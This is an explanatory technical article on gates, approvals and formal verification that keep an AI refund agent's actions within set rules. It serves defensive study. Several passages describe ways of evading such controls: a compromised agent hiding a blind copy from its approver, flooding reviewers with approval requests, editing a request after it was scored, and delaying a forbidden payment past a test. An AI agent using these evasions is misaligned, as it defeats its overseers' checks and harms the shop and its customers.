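| Rule | Faults released, first run | Faults released, second run | Harmless changes refused, second run |
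|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 7 of 87 | 0 of 87 | 2 of 87 |
| Weighted sum, vendor's numbers | 80 of 87 | 80 of 87 | 0 of 87 |
| Weighted sum, tuned in hindsight | 7 of 87 | 0 of 87 | 2 of 87 |
| Path and format only | 62 of 87 | 62 of 87 | 0 of 87 |

The tuned sum made the same decision as the conjunction on every case in both runs. The study tried the vendor's three weights in all six orders with 19 thresholds each, and 30 of the 114 combinations matched the conjunction completely. Agreement ended at a threshold of 0.25, as the proof implies. With the vendor's own numbers, the sum caught only seven faults. All seven involved renamed test files, which set off two detectors at once and brought the sum to 0.70.

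The zeros in the second run show only that the improved detectors catch the faults that prompted the improvement. For a fairer test, OpenAI's Codex, a model from another company, wrote 124 new cases. It had access to the policy and a public description of the three checks, but not to the gate or the earlier cases. On these cases, the conjunction released 35 of 79 faults and refused 1 of 45 harmless changes. The tuned sum released the same 35 faults, and the sum with the vendor's numbers released 78.

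Nineteen of the 35 faults that the gate released had explanations other than a weak detector. Two resulted from an error in the test set-up, and the gate refused them once the error was fixed. Eleven contained placeholder passwords, which the scanner ignores by design, and six weakened tests in a way that the detector was never meant to catch. If these 17 intended omissions are excluded, the gate released 16 of the remaining 62 faults, or 26 per cent. Seven of the 16 hid credentials, for instance by splitting them across lines, eight disabled tests during collection, and one disguised a file path with Unicode characters.

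These results are good evidence about the rules, because the rules all read the same detector outputs and differences between them come from how they combine those outputs. The proof explains the pattern. The results are weak evidence about the gate. The percentages don't estimate how often it would fail in use, because the cases are invented methods and not a sample of real changes. In the 174-case study, the same author designed the gate, wrote the cases and defined what counted as a fault, so a perfect result mainly shows that the gate recognises the faults its author thought of. Outsiders can't repeat that test because the gate's code is private.

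Neither rule can make up for a missing detector. Besanson shows that a combination of gates detects exactly the kinds of fault that at least one member detects. In a simulated purchasing system, three gates all missed values that were wrong but plausible, and so did their combination.

### Binding an approval to one version of an action

A person's approval can be one of the mandatory checks. The shop's approval rule already required the refund number, amount and card to match, but other things can change between approval and payment. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, an approval lapses if the context, rules, software component, input or output differs from the version the reviewer saw. Even with a valid approval, the gate must run every check again before it acts.

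European payment rules contain a narrower requirement of this kind, described in *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026). The code that authorises a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the code. The paper also audits ten agent runtimes, the software that runs agents and carries out their tool calls, and finds that many approvals are looser. The link between an approval and what runs could be measured in eight of the runtimes, and in four of those, what ran could still be changed after approval.

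An approval also depends on what the approver sees. In one test, a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent has been compromised, so it blind-copies an attacker and leaves this out of its description to the approver. All 15 language models acting as approvers accepted the agent's description. When trusted software generated the description from the actual email instead, all 15 refused. Over a wider set of attacks, this change raised the share the models caught from 30 to 98 per cent. The models also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material. No people took part as approvers, so the figures don't measure how well people would do.

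Matching the visible details of an approved action may not be enough. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of an approved invoice whose vendor is blocked before payment. The approval should lapse even though the invoice is unchanged, so the proposed system also ties the approval to the state of the task. In the shop, a manager might approve a refund "to the card on file", and a thief might then change that card. The refund would still match the approved wording. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) describes a similar problem in software development, called *approval laundering*, in which the record names a command but omits the further effects it triggers. The shop can avoid the problem by resolving "the card on file" to a particular card before the manager decides. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) adds a final comparison when the browser sends the payment. If the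 recipient or amount differs from the approved one, the system cancels the payment and asks for approval again.

*Trust Is Not a Score* tests its approval rules on 18 handwritten traces, each with an expected outcome. The full design matched all 18. A conjunction of current values, with no memory of earlier versions, matched 12. A version that accepted old checks and approvals after the context or policy had changed matched 13, and one designed as if a reviewer were always available matched 16. In the full design, if a required review can't take place in time, the action is delayed or stopped, never automatically approved. The author wrote both the traces and the rules, so the perfect score shows only that the two are consistent, while the lower scores show which errors the added memory prevents.

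A further study in the same paper uses 24 episodes in which an agent tries to merge changes into the protected main copy of a code base. A language model wrote the episodes without seeing the gate's code. Two separate sessions of another model, GPT-6 Sol, read the policy and labelled all 72 attempts identically, with 30 to allow, 30 to review and 12 to block. The gate matched every label, but so did a separately written program that tracked the same versions, expiry times and retries, so the study found no advantage for the proposed design over ordinary software with the same memory. Both sessions used the same model and policy, so they could share mistakes. The study did not test what happens when a required reviewer is unavailable.

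### Why another failed check cannot open a closed gate

Eslamimehr applies a conjunction to a larger decision, whether a version of an AI model may go into service. The developer records the evidence in a *manifest*, a digitally signed file that identifies the exact model, prompt and tools. For each of six kinds of risk, such as cyberattack and fraud, the manifest gives a measured risk *q* and a limit β. SAGE calls the condition a release predicate, where "release" means deploying the model and not carrying out a single action:

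`eligible if and only if the signature is valid, and the manifest has not expired, and no blocking problem is open, and access control, monitoring, rollback, security and approval are all ready, and q ≤ β for every kind of risk`

Eslamimehr proves that this predicate is *monotone*, meaning that an ineligible manifest stays ineligible when someone lowers a limit, withdraws one of the readiness items, adds a blocking problem, lets the manifest expire or invalidates the signature. An ineligible manifest has at least one false condition. None of these changes can make a false condition true, so the whole conjunction remains false.

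Likewise, if the refund gate is refusing a refund, lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.10 or withdrawing a manager's approval can't release it. In an emergency, staff can therefore tighten any limit without working out how it interacts with the others. A rule with a fallback can lose this property. Suppose the shop pays refunds under $20 without a score whenever the classifier is down. A $15 refund that scored 0.40 would be refused while the classifier is working but released if the classifier crashes.

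In a weighted sum with positive weights, as in a conjunction, raising a risk signal or lowering the threshold can't turn a refusal into a release, so monotonicity alone is no reason to prefer a conjunction. However, one failed check always closes an open conjunction, while a sum may stay open. The theorem doesn't establish that the measurements are accurate, so a new test that reports a lower risk can make a model eligible even if the test is wrong. Eslamimehr has specified the signing and approval services but hasn't deployed them, although a model checker has verified two small abstract models of the design.

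Besanson proves a related result, that adding a gate never makes the combined decision more permissive, provided that no gate changes the action. In the purchasing simulation, one gate replaces an unreliable unit price with a trusted one. This changes the value of the order, which a second gate has already compared with a spending limit. In a run of 10,164 decisions designed to produce this conflict, running each gate only once let through 239 orders that broke a limit after correction. Running every gate again on the corrected order let through no such orders.

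When two gates can both correct a request, their order matters too. Correcting the price and then cutting the quantity to fit the budget gave a different result from the reverse order in 86 of 243 combinations. The shop's gate avoids these problems because it never edits a request.

### Where scores help

Every check in a conjunction wrongly refuses some harmless actions, and these refusals accumulate. If ten independent checks each stop 2 per cent of honest refunds, together they stop about 18 per cent. Correct refusals can also be expensive. In Besanson's simulation, no gate held an order that had clean data, proper authority and enough budget, but in the ordinary scenario, holding orders with faulty data cost about 5 per cent of the total order value. With tight budgets, the held orders were worth six times as much as those that went through. *Trust Is Not a Score* warns that a fail-closed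 gate can do harm, for example by delaying medical care, but it doesn't measure the harm from refusals in a working system.

Referring doubtful actions to people shifts the burden to the reviewers. Surapani and colleagues warn that people who receive too many confirmation requests approve them mechanically. An attacker can exploit this by having an agent send a flood of requests. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that limits such floods, but in tests with a simulated human approver, flooding still succeeded 45 to 60 per cent of the time.

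A score can reduce the number of approval requests by picking out the cases that need attention. Surapani and colleagues recommend fixed checks for non-negotiable constraints and a risk score to decide whether an otherwise permitted action needs a person's approval or extra logging. SAGE refers a case to a reviewer when its uncertainty is high or when the two least risky responses have nearly the same risk. If no reviewer has authority to handle the case, it refuses. Besanson accepts weighted sums for choosing among actions that have passed every mandatory check.

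A sum of the scores can also catch several weak warnings that each fall just short of a cut-off. The shop could add this sum as a further mandatory check, after the others. The new check could only block refunds, so it could not let through one that had failed another check.

When a refund fails the score check, the shop could refer it to a manager if it scores from 0.20 up to 0.60 and refuse it if it scores higher. If a $60 refund to the original card scored 0.31, it would go to a manager. If the manager approved it and the gate paid it, the payment would violate the rule that every paid refund must score below 0.20. The shop could add an exception to the rule for refunds that a manager has approved for the exact amount and card. Alternatively, the manager could issue the refund from a staff account, which would leave the rule unchanged, but the rule would then cover only the refunds that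 the agent makes.

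## Checking that a gate can enforce the condition

The shop can write a rule with an exact meaning that no gate could enforce, so it should test each rule before building on it. Suppose it wants four things from its refund agent:

- No payment goes out unless the refund scored below 0.20.
- The shop eventually pays every valid refund, meaning every refund that has passed all its checks.
- The agent's reply to one customer doesn't depend on another customer's data.
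- No customer comes to harm.

The threshold rule is the only one a gate can enforce exactly as written. The others fail for different reasons, and the reason determines what the shop can replace each one with.

### Monitors that can only halt a run

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system access controls work this way. The paper proves that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

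The proof assumes that the monitor observes only the current run, not the others the program might have produced, so whether a run satisfies the rule must depend on that run alone. The monitor also can't observe future steps. If the steps so far break the rule, it has to halt the program even if later steps would have brought the run back into compliance, because the program might stop before taking them. The rule must therefore forbid every continuation of a forbidden beginning. Finally, the monitor has to act after a finite number of steps, so every run that breaks the rule must have a finite beginning that already breaks it. Together, these requirements define a safety property.

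The refund gate is milder than Schneider's monitor because it refuses one payment and lets the agent continue. This does not change the result. Schneider notes that allowing a monitor to report the refused step to the program, which can then try another, does not let it enforce any more rules.

The threshold rule passes the test because it is a safety property and the gate has the score before the money moves. The promise to pay every valid refund fails the test because it is a liveness property, and an unpaid refund might still be paid later. Schneider gives the similar case of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except providing the service, but the seller may still choose to do nothing. Similarly, halting the refund agent would leave valid refunds unpaid.

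A deadline turns the promise into a safety property. If a valid refund is still unpaid after five days, the trace violates "the shop pays every valid refund within five days", whatever happens next. A monitor that can only halt the agent still can't enforce this rule, because time keeps passing after the agent halts. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. If the limit counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program, because a halted program takes no more steps.

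Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors that can stop every action, and required enforcement to be both sound and transparent. They found that a halting monitor can enforce a safety property in this sense if and only if a computer can decide whether any given finite run complies, and a run with no actions complies. The condition on runs with no actions ensures that halting the program at the start does not itself break the rule.

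### Holding actions back and adding new ones

A monitor that can do more than halt a program can enforce more rules. Ligatti and colleagues model such a monitor as an *edit automaton*, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. It can withhold actions while letting the program continue as if they had taken effect, then carry them all out once the whole sequence complies.

Suppose the shop requires a receipt after every payment. If a halting monitor lets a payment through, the agent may never send the receipt. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the agent submits the receipt and then let both through in order.

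This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do, so during a valid run the monitor repeatedly reaches points where it can release everything it has held back. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit.

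The promise to pay every valid refund is not a renewal property if refunds overlap. Suppose refund 2 becomes valid before the shop pays refund 1, refund 3 becomes valid before it pays refund 2, and so on. The shop eventually pays every refund, but at every moment some refund is still waiting. A gate that holds payments until nothing is outstanding would hold them forever. The gate could instead insert each payment as soon as the refund became valid, but this would change runs in which the agent was going to pay anyway, so the gate would not be transparent.

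A gate can't hold back an action until a later event if that event depends on the action. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a monitor that tries to fake sending an email and then waits for the reply, which can't come because nobody received the email. The refund gate has the same problem if the receipt must quote a transaction number from the payment service, because the agent can't write the receipt until the payment has gone through.

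*What Can Be Enforced?* uses the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment to show a limit of gates that can't delay an action. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it interferes with runs in which the confirmation would have come. Letting the gate substitute another action doesn't make this rule enforceable.

### Which events the gate controls

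A gate can't enforce even a safety property if it can't prevent the event that violates it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) separates the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. Hublet and colleagues further divide the controllable actions into those a monitor can suppress and those it can cause. The refund gate can suppress a payment, but it can only observe a score or a complaint.

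For rules of the form "always φ", where φ doesn't depend on later events, Hublet and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always decide whether such a monitor can enforce the rule. However, they also found a form of rule that is always enforceable, and every enforceable rule of this kind is equivalent to one in that form. At the step where a violation occurs, there must be an event that the gate could have suppressed, or an event must be missing that it could have caused. A violation of the threshold rule looks like this, for some refund *r*, amount *a* and card *c*:

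`paid(r, a, c) and not once (there is an s such that scored(r, a, c, s) and 0 ≤ s < 0.20)`

The rule is enforceable because every violation includes a payment, which the gate can suppress. If the gate is instead notified of payments only after the money has moved, it can observe "paid" but not suppress it. The gate then cannot enforce the rule, although the formula is the same.

A gate that can cause events can enforce deadlines. In later work, Hublet and colleagues built WhyEnf, a tool that can act just before the clock advances. Under the 30-day deletion rule, WhyEnf can trigger the deletion if the system hasn't carried it out in time. Similarly, the shop's gate could start any valid refund payment still outstanding near the end of the fifth day. Hublet and colleagues put each event in only one class, so the shop would have to treat the agent's payment request and a payment the gate starts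 as different events.

The gate must also be fast enough. If *t* is the time between clock ticks, the condition is:

`t > system time + 2 × communication time + gate time`

All three times are worst cases. With 200 milliseconds for the system, 50 for each message and 100 for the gate, the ticks must be more than 400 milliseconds apart, so a clock that ticks once a second would work. Even with such a clock, the gate can only order a payment, so if the bank rejects it, the customer still has no money on the sixth day.

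### Satisfied for good, violated for good, or undecided

A monitor often can't determine during a run whether the run will satisfy a rule. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, therefore uses three verdicts. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the rule, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

For "the shop eventually pays refund 41", the verdict is inconclusive until the payment and true from then on. For the threshold rule, it is inconclusive until a forbidden payment makes it false. It can't become true while further payments are possible, because the next one might break the rule. A gate that released refunds only on a verdict of "true" would therefore never release any. The gate should instead refuse a payment that would make the verdict false. It can still fail closed when a score is missing,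 because that score is information the gate needs now, while the verdict is inconclusive only because future payments are unknown.

The verdict on the promise to pay every valid refund is always inconclusive, because a new refund may arrive and an old one may still get paid. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) replaces such verdicts with probabilistic predictions and confidence scores. For a system that behaves randomly, the method guarantees that the prediction eventually becomes correct. These predictions could help the shop notice that refunds are piling up, but they don't identify a violation for the gate to block.

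Some rules can stop being worth monitoring partway through a run. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) gives an example that amounts to "the second event is an audit, or audits keep happening forever". If the second event is an audit, the rule is permanently satisfied. Otherwise, no finite trace can show whether the rule is satisfied or violated.

The verdict also depends on what the monitor can observe. In *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, the monitor reports "true" or "false" only if its observations establish the answer, and otherwise gives a third, inconclusive verdict. Other designs add a fourth. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes monitors for simulated missions, including medical evacuations. On one event, the four-verdict design gave a provisional verdict, while an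 independent tool with only two verdicts reported a definite violation. The monitors took microseconds per call, excluding language model and network time, so speed is unlikely to rule out this kind of checking.

### Rules that compare runs

A customer asks the agent how long refunds take, and the agent replies "about three days". The trace records the reply, but not what the agent would have written if another customer's record had been different. To find out, the shop would need a second run that differs only in that record. Schneider uses information-flow rules as his example of rules that no monitor of single runs can enforce exactly.

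Refusing an action can break a rule that restricts information flow. Stopping more runs never violates a safety property, but Schneider points out that two values may be unrelated across all possible runs and yet correlated across some of them, so stopping the other runs can create a correlation. Suppose the gate stops all refunds once the day's total reaches $10,000. A customer who is refused a $48 refund at noon learns that other customers have claimed a lot of money that morning, because the gate's answer depends on their claims.

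A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule about single runs that implies the one the shop wants. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending messages after it reads a file. The shop could forbid the agent from opening any record except that of the customer it is answering. This would also block harmless uses, such as checking whether someone else in the household has already returned the lamp. The stricter rule must cover every way data can reach the agent, including search results and notes from earlier conversations. Schneider gives the same warning about "send", since a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find.

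The rule "no customer comes to harm" has the same problem as the earlier rule against paying fraudulent refunds. Nothing the gate observes before the payment establishes whether a customer will come to harm, so the shop has to use a rule about the score instead.

*What Can Be Enforced?* proves that a gate can enforce a safety property if it can recognise every acceptable beginning of a run from a fixed set of externally supplied yes-or-no facts. One example rule forbids an assistant from emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. A fallible classifier has to judge whether a text contains personal information, so the theorem covers this rule only if we assume the classifier is correct.

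### Approving a whole program in advance

So far, the gate has judged actions one at a time, as the agent proposes them. An agent can also write a program, such as a script that processes 300 returned lamps, and the shop might want to approve the script before running it. Approval would then have to cover everything the script might do.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper that makes this decision from the code. A *checkable rulebook* is a finite rule under which every program it covers has a *certificate*. A certificate is finite evidence that a procedure can check in finite time, although searching for one may take forever. For example, a certificate that a script makes a forbidden payment could be the number of steps the script takes to make it. The checker runs the script for that many steps and sees whether it has made the payment.

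The theorem asks whether a rulebook can cover all the programs on one side of a rule and none on the other:

| Rule for the program | All violating programs? | All compliant programs? |
|---|---|---|
| It never performs a forbidden action | yes | no |
| Its output is the same for either value of a secret | no | no |
| It eventually answers every input | no | no |

The proof for forbidden actions relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If a program does stop, running it will eventually confirm this. If a second procedure could confirm that a program never stops, for every program that never does, then running both procedures side by side would decide whether any program stops. This would contradict Turing's result, so the second procedure cannot exist.

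For any program M, we can write a script that runs M internally and makes a forbidden payment only if M stops. The script is safe exactly when M never stops. A rulebook that covered every safe script and no unsafe one would therefore give us a way to confirm that M never stops for every M where this is true, which is impossible. Pérez-Acle takes this construction from earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues. For the rule about secrets, one script publishes the secret only if M stops, so it leaks exactly when M stops. Another publishes 0 immediately for one value of the secret, and for the other value publishes 0 only if M stops, so it leaks exactly when M never stops. A rulebook therefore can't cover exactly the scripts that are safe or exactly the scripts that leak.

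A short script with no hidden code can pose this problem. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture. A script could test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and make a forbidden payment if it found a counterexample, so certifying the script as safe would mean proving the conjecture.

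Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given sound rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't contain that certificate, because the program would then be unsafe. The search therefore never ends, and the program is safe but uncertified. It is longer than the rulebook's checker by only a fixed amount. In tests with four checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the extra code was 938 to 949 characters long.

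The theorem needs no cryptographic assumptions, unlike some other limits on gates. It assumes only that programs can express any computation and have no limit on their running time. A rulebook can cover all programs that visibly do a particular thing, such as publishing a signed statement before acting, because a finite record is enough to show that they have done it. It can't cover all programs that meet a "never" or an "always eventually" condition.

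### What a time limit changes

Real systems limit how long a script may run. With a limit of *T* steps, the gatekeeper can always answer the question by running the script in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where its actions have no outside effect. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. If running the checker inside another program increases its running time by only a constant factor, the checker needs at least *T*/*c* steps on some programs, where *c* is a constant.

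The proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. The program performs the forbidden action if the checker approves and does nothing if the checker refuses. Any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to act within the limit is therefore wrong.

Pérez-Acle tried this construction on eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the whole limit was right every time. The other seven, including one that ran the program for half the limit, were wrong every time on the programs written to defeat them. A faster checker can avoid such errors only by giving no answer in some cases.

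Limited memory doesn't solve the problem either. A program with 100 bits of memory can be in about 10³⁰ different states, so it may run for about that many steps before it has to repeat one.

### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

The gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program correctly. Let *P* be the set of all compliant programs, *O* the ones that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, and *A* the ones that it does admit. It needs only:

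`O ⊆ A ⊆ P`

The condition is that the gatekeeper admits every program it must (the set *O*) and none that breaks the rule (those outside *P*). Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can meet this condition if and only if a procedure can decide membership in some set between *O* and *P*. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, a procedure that eventually confirms every member of such a set is enough.

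The shop could write a template for scripts that work through a finite list and send each refund to the gate. It could require the gatekeeper to admit scripts that match the template and let it refuse all others. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, similarly admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest.

A simple list can exclude many harmless programs. Pérez-Acle examined every model of a program with three, four or five states and admitted only those in which the forbidden action appeared nowhere. This rule admitted no unsafe models, but the share of safe models it admitted fell from 71.9 per cent with three states to 47.3 per cent with five. A computer can classify models this small exactly, so safe models were excluded because the list was crude, not because of the theorem.

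The theorem shows that difficult programs exist, but not how common they are. To estimate this, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and most of those performed the forbidden action early. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test that ran each program for 8 steps missed 30.2 per cent, a 16-step test missed 2.9 per cent, and a 32-step test missed 0.2 per cent. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two programs and a 128-step test missed none.

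Running the test for more steps didn't remove every error in checking whether the output depended on a secret. With limits of 64 steps or more, the test still wrongly rejected 0.03 to 0.37 per cent of compliant programs, depending on program length. At 4,096 steps, it wrongly rejected 5,434 programs. All of them published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but at different speeds, so one output was longer than the other when the test stopped.

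These results support the reply that the theorem describes the worst case and isn't a problem for a gate that may refuse whatever it can't certify. Pérez-Acle accepts both points and doesn't claim that deployed agents fail. But the low error rates don't apply to the shop, because its scripts aren't random sequences of instructions. An ordinary bug might take effect only at the 250th lamp, long after a short test has ended. Someone who wants to get past the gatekeeper can also delay a forbidden payment until the test is over.

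The shop doesn't have to certify scripts for the threshold rule. It can let them run and send every payment to the gate. Each decision then depends on a finite history, and the gate can block a forbidden payment regardless of what the script would have done later. Ligatti and colleagues cite a result by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider that monitors with access to a program's text can enforce strictly more rules than analyzing the program in advance can. However, judging payments one at a time can leave a job partly finished, which advance approval could avoid. If the gate refuses the 250th refund and the script stops, the shop has already paid the first 249 and has to work out what to do about the rest.

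## Proving that the gate obeys its condition

A gate can enforce the threshold rule, but the shop still has to show that its own gate does. A computer can check all 102 possible cases of a single comparison. But the gate also waits for scores, refers some refunds to a person and may score the same request more than once, so a proof has to cover sequences of steps as well as single decisions.

### A model of the refund gate

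The abstract model follows one refund, which is always in one of five states: idle (proposed but not yet scored), scored, awaiting a person, released, or refused. The model also records the stored score, if there is one, and whether that score is *current*. A score is current if the classifier computed it from the amount and card that the request now contains. The refund begins idle, with no score, and seven transitions are possible:

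| Transition | From | To | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | idle | scored | The classifier scores the request as it stands, and the gate stores the result |
| Time out | idle | refused | No score arrives in time |
| Release | scored | released | Possible only if the stored score is at least 0 and below 0.20 |
| Refer | scored | awaiting a person | Possible only if the stored score is outside that range |
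| Refuse | scored | refused | Possible only if the stored score is outside that range |
| Decline | awaiting a person | refused | The person turns the refund down |
| Return | awaiting a person | idle | The person asks for a new score, and the gate erases the old one |

A manager can pay a refund that scored 0.31 only from a staff account, which the model leaves out.

The condition to prove is an invariant:

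`released → the stored score s is current, and 0 ≤ s < 0.20`

### The proof by induction

An induction proof shows that a condition holds at the start and that no transition can break it. The condition then holds after one step, therefore after two, and so on for any number of steps.

The invariant is too weak to prove this way by itself. Suppose a refund is in the scored state with a score of 0.07 that is out of date. The invariant holds, because the shop hasn't released the refund, but the release transition would break it. No run of the model reaches this situation, but the invariant alone doesn't exclude it. The proof therefore uses a stronger condition with two parts:

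- In the states scored, awaiting a person and released, the stored score is current.
- In the released state, the stored score is also at least 0 and below 0.20.

At the start the refund is idle, and neither part applies to idle refunds. The transitions preserve the condition for these reasons:

- *Score* stores a number that the classifier has just computed from the present request, so the score is current.
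- *Release* begins in the scored state, where the score is current by assumption. It happens only if the score is in the permitted range, and it changes neither the request nor the score, so both parts hold afterwards.
- *Refer* also begins with a current score and changes neither the request nor the score.
- *Time out*, *refuse*, *decline* and *return* lead to the refused or idle state, where the condition requires nothing.

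No transition leaves the released state. The stronger condition therefore holds in every state the model can reach, and the invariant follows from it. The proof covers runs of any length, including one where a manager sends the same request back for scoring a thousand times.

### A fault and its counterexample

Suppose scored requests wait in a database table that the agent can still write to. The model then needs an eighth transition, *edit*, which changes the amount or card of a scored refund but keeps the old score. The induction fails at *edit* because the refund stays in the scored state while its score becomes out of date.

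A *model checker* is a program that would find this fault without anyone attempting a proof. It begins with the initial state, tries every possible transition, then tries every transition from the states it has just reached. It continues until it finds a violation or runs out of new states. If it searches one level at a time, the first violation it finds is also one of the shortest. With example values filled in, it would return this trace:

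| Step | Transition | State | Request | Stored score | Current? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | idle | $48, original card | none | – |
| 1 | Score | scored | $48, original card | 0.07 | yes |
| 2 | Edit | scored | $480, new card | 0.07 | no |
| 3 | Release | released | $480, new card | 0.07 | no |

The shop could repair the gate by erasing the score whenever anyone edits the request, so that the refund becomes idle again. The induction then works because editing leads to a state where the condition requires nothing. Alternatively, the gate could keep a copy of what the classifier read and compare it with the request just before payment. This repair fails if the agent can edit the request between the comparison and the payment. To prevent this, the gate would have to compare and pay in one uninterruptible operation, or send its own copy to the payment service.

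Ferrando proves a general version of the result for gates that allow or block actions. The proof assumes that every action passes through the gate, that the gate handles actions one at a time, that it rejects every action that would break the rule, and that a rejection or failure stops the action. The proof is by induction over completed actions. The rule allows the initial empty history. A blocked action adds nothing to the history, and the gate checks each action against the history before releasing it, so the history still obeys the rule.

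The second assumption is easy to overlook. If the shop allows one refund per order and two requests for the same order arrive together, each check finds no earlier refund and the shop pays both. Ferrando notes that an ordered log of events doesn't prevent this, so the gate needs to check and release in a single operation, or the shop needs a separate argument about simultaneous requests.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) is mainly about the gap between approval and action. It models a system that checks authority at the moment an action takes effect, and proves, among other things, that nobody can use a single-use permission twice. The proof assumes that whoever issues permissions is honest and that identifiers are unique, and doesn't cover recovery after a crash.

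### Testing the model itself

A model checker may find no violation even when the model is wrong. Suppose an engineer mistypes the release condition so that it can never hold. No refund would reach the "released" state, so the invariant would hold without showing that the gate works. The shop should therefore also use the model checker to check whether any run reaches "released".

Another test is to add faults deliberately and check that the search finds them. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) models the checks on agents that set themselves new tasks. The search found no violations in the complete model, which had 340 reachable states and 419 transitions. It then found a counterexample in each of 13 variants, which had one defect apiece, such as a missing check on whether information was fresh. The paper presents these counts as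 tests of this model, not as evidence about programs of unlimited size.

A model can also leave out events that matter. The refund model doesn't include crashes, but a payment service might send the money and then lose its connection before confirming. A gate that retried would pay twice. *AID-Guard* (2026) includes lost responses and retries in its models of an authorisation system. One of them has 312 reachable states and 7,192 transitions, and the paper calls the search exhaustive only within the stated bounds.

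### What each method covers and costs

Model checking is one of four common ways to verify a gate. Dantas and colleagues found it to be the most common in research on language-model agents. The methods differ in what a successful result covers:

| Method | What it examines | What a successful result covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit-state model checking | A finite model | Every reachable state within the chosen bounds | The number of states grows quickly |
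| Probabilistic model checking | A finite model with probabilities on its transitions | The probability of an outcome over all the model's runs | Someone has to supply the probabilities |
| Satisfiability solving | A formula translated from the decision code | Every input to one decision | Some formulas are too hard to solve, and sequences need extra work |
| Proof assistant | Definitions and a proof | Every run, with any number of steps or refunds | Skilled labour |

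**Explicit-state model checking.** TLA+ is a language for describing a system by its possible initial states and next steps, and TLC is a model checker for it. TLC searches a finite instance of the description, so engineers have to choose fixed values for quantities such as the number of agents (*AgentRFC*, 2026).

TLC counts each combination of values as a separate state. If the refund model only distinguishes scores that permit release from scores that don't, one refund has seven reachable states before the fault is added. Ten refunds side by side have 7¹⁰, or about 282 million. Because the refunds are interchangeable, recording only how many are in each state reduces the total to 8,008. Engineers can tell TLC to use this symmetry.

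The search can still become too large to finish. *Pramana* (2026), which describes a protocol for checking agents' claims, splits its TLA+ check into three small models that use symmetry. TLC finished all three, covering 38,563 states without a violation. A larger configuration, with only three claims, two agents, two verifiers and one person receiving the results, ran out of computing power after more than 166 million states. TLC had found no violation, but because the search was unfinished, it doesn't establish the invariant even for that configuration.

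The bounds can hide faults. *Pramana*'s small models limit the audit log to six entries, so they can't reveal an error that first appears at the seventh. *TraceFix* (2026), which checks how agents coordinate, reports a violation when a message queue would exceed its bound, so an engineer at least learns that the bound was reached.

*Agent Control Protocol* (2026) comes closest to the refund gate, because it checks a gate that uses a risk score. The basic TLA+ model has two agents, four capabilities, three resources and a log of at most five entries. It leaves out the parts of the score that depend on context and history, so the completed check covers the gate's logic with a simpler score than the full design uses.

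**Probabilistic model checking.** PRISM is a model checker that accepts a probability for each transition and calculates how likely an outcome is. Suppose the classifier gives one harmful refund in ten a score below 0.20, so the gate releases it. If a manager resubmitted every harmful refund the gate held, up to two more times, and the scores were independent, the chance of eventual release would rise from 10 to about 27 per cent. PRISM can do such calculations for much larger models, but someone has to measure the one-in-ten rate and justify the assumption of independence.

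Eslamimehr uses PRISM to check two small models of SAGE, the design for controlling generative AI systems. The first has 9 states and 13 transitions and concerns disclosure, in which the operator passes information about a case to an outside party. PRISM confirmed that no run reaches disclosure without authorisation. The second has 8 states and 11 transitions and follows a model version through its time in service. PRISM confirmed three properties:

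- The version is active only if it meets every prerequisite.
- Every breach leads in one step to containment or to an earlier version.
- Once the approval expires or the version changes materially, it becomes inactive.

PRISM also gave a probability of 0.02 for an unsafe completion, which is the product of two numbers that Eslamimehr put into the model, 0.50 and 0.04. The paper describes its nonzero results as "illustrative parameters, not measurements of any language model or population". The yes-or-no results depend only on which transitions exist, not on how likely they are. Eslamimehr adds that PRISM doesn't prove that the detectors are accurate, that the infrastructure works or that the operators will respond properly.

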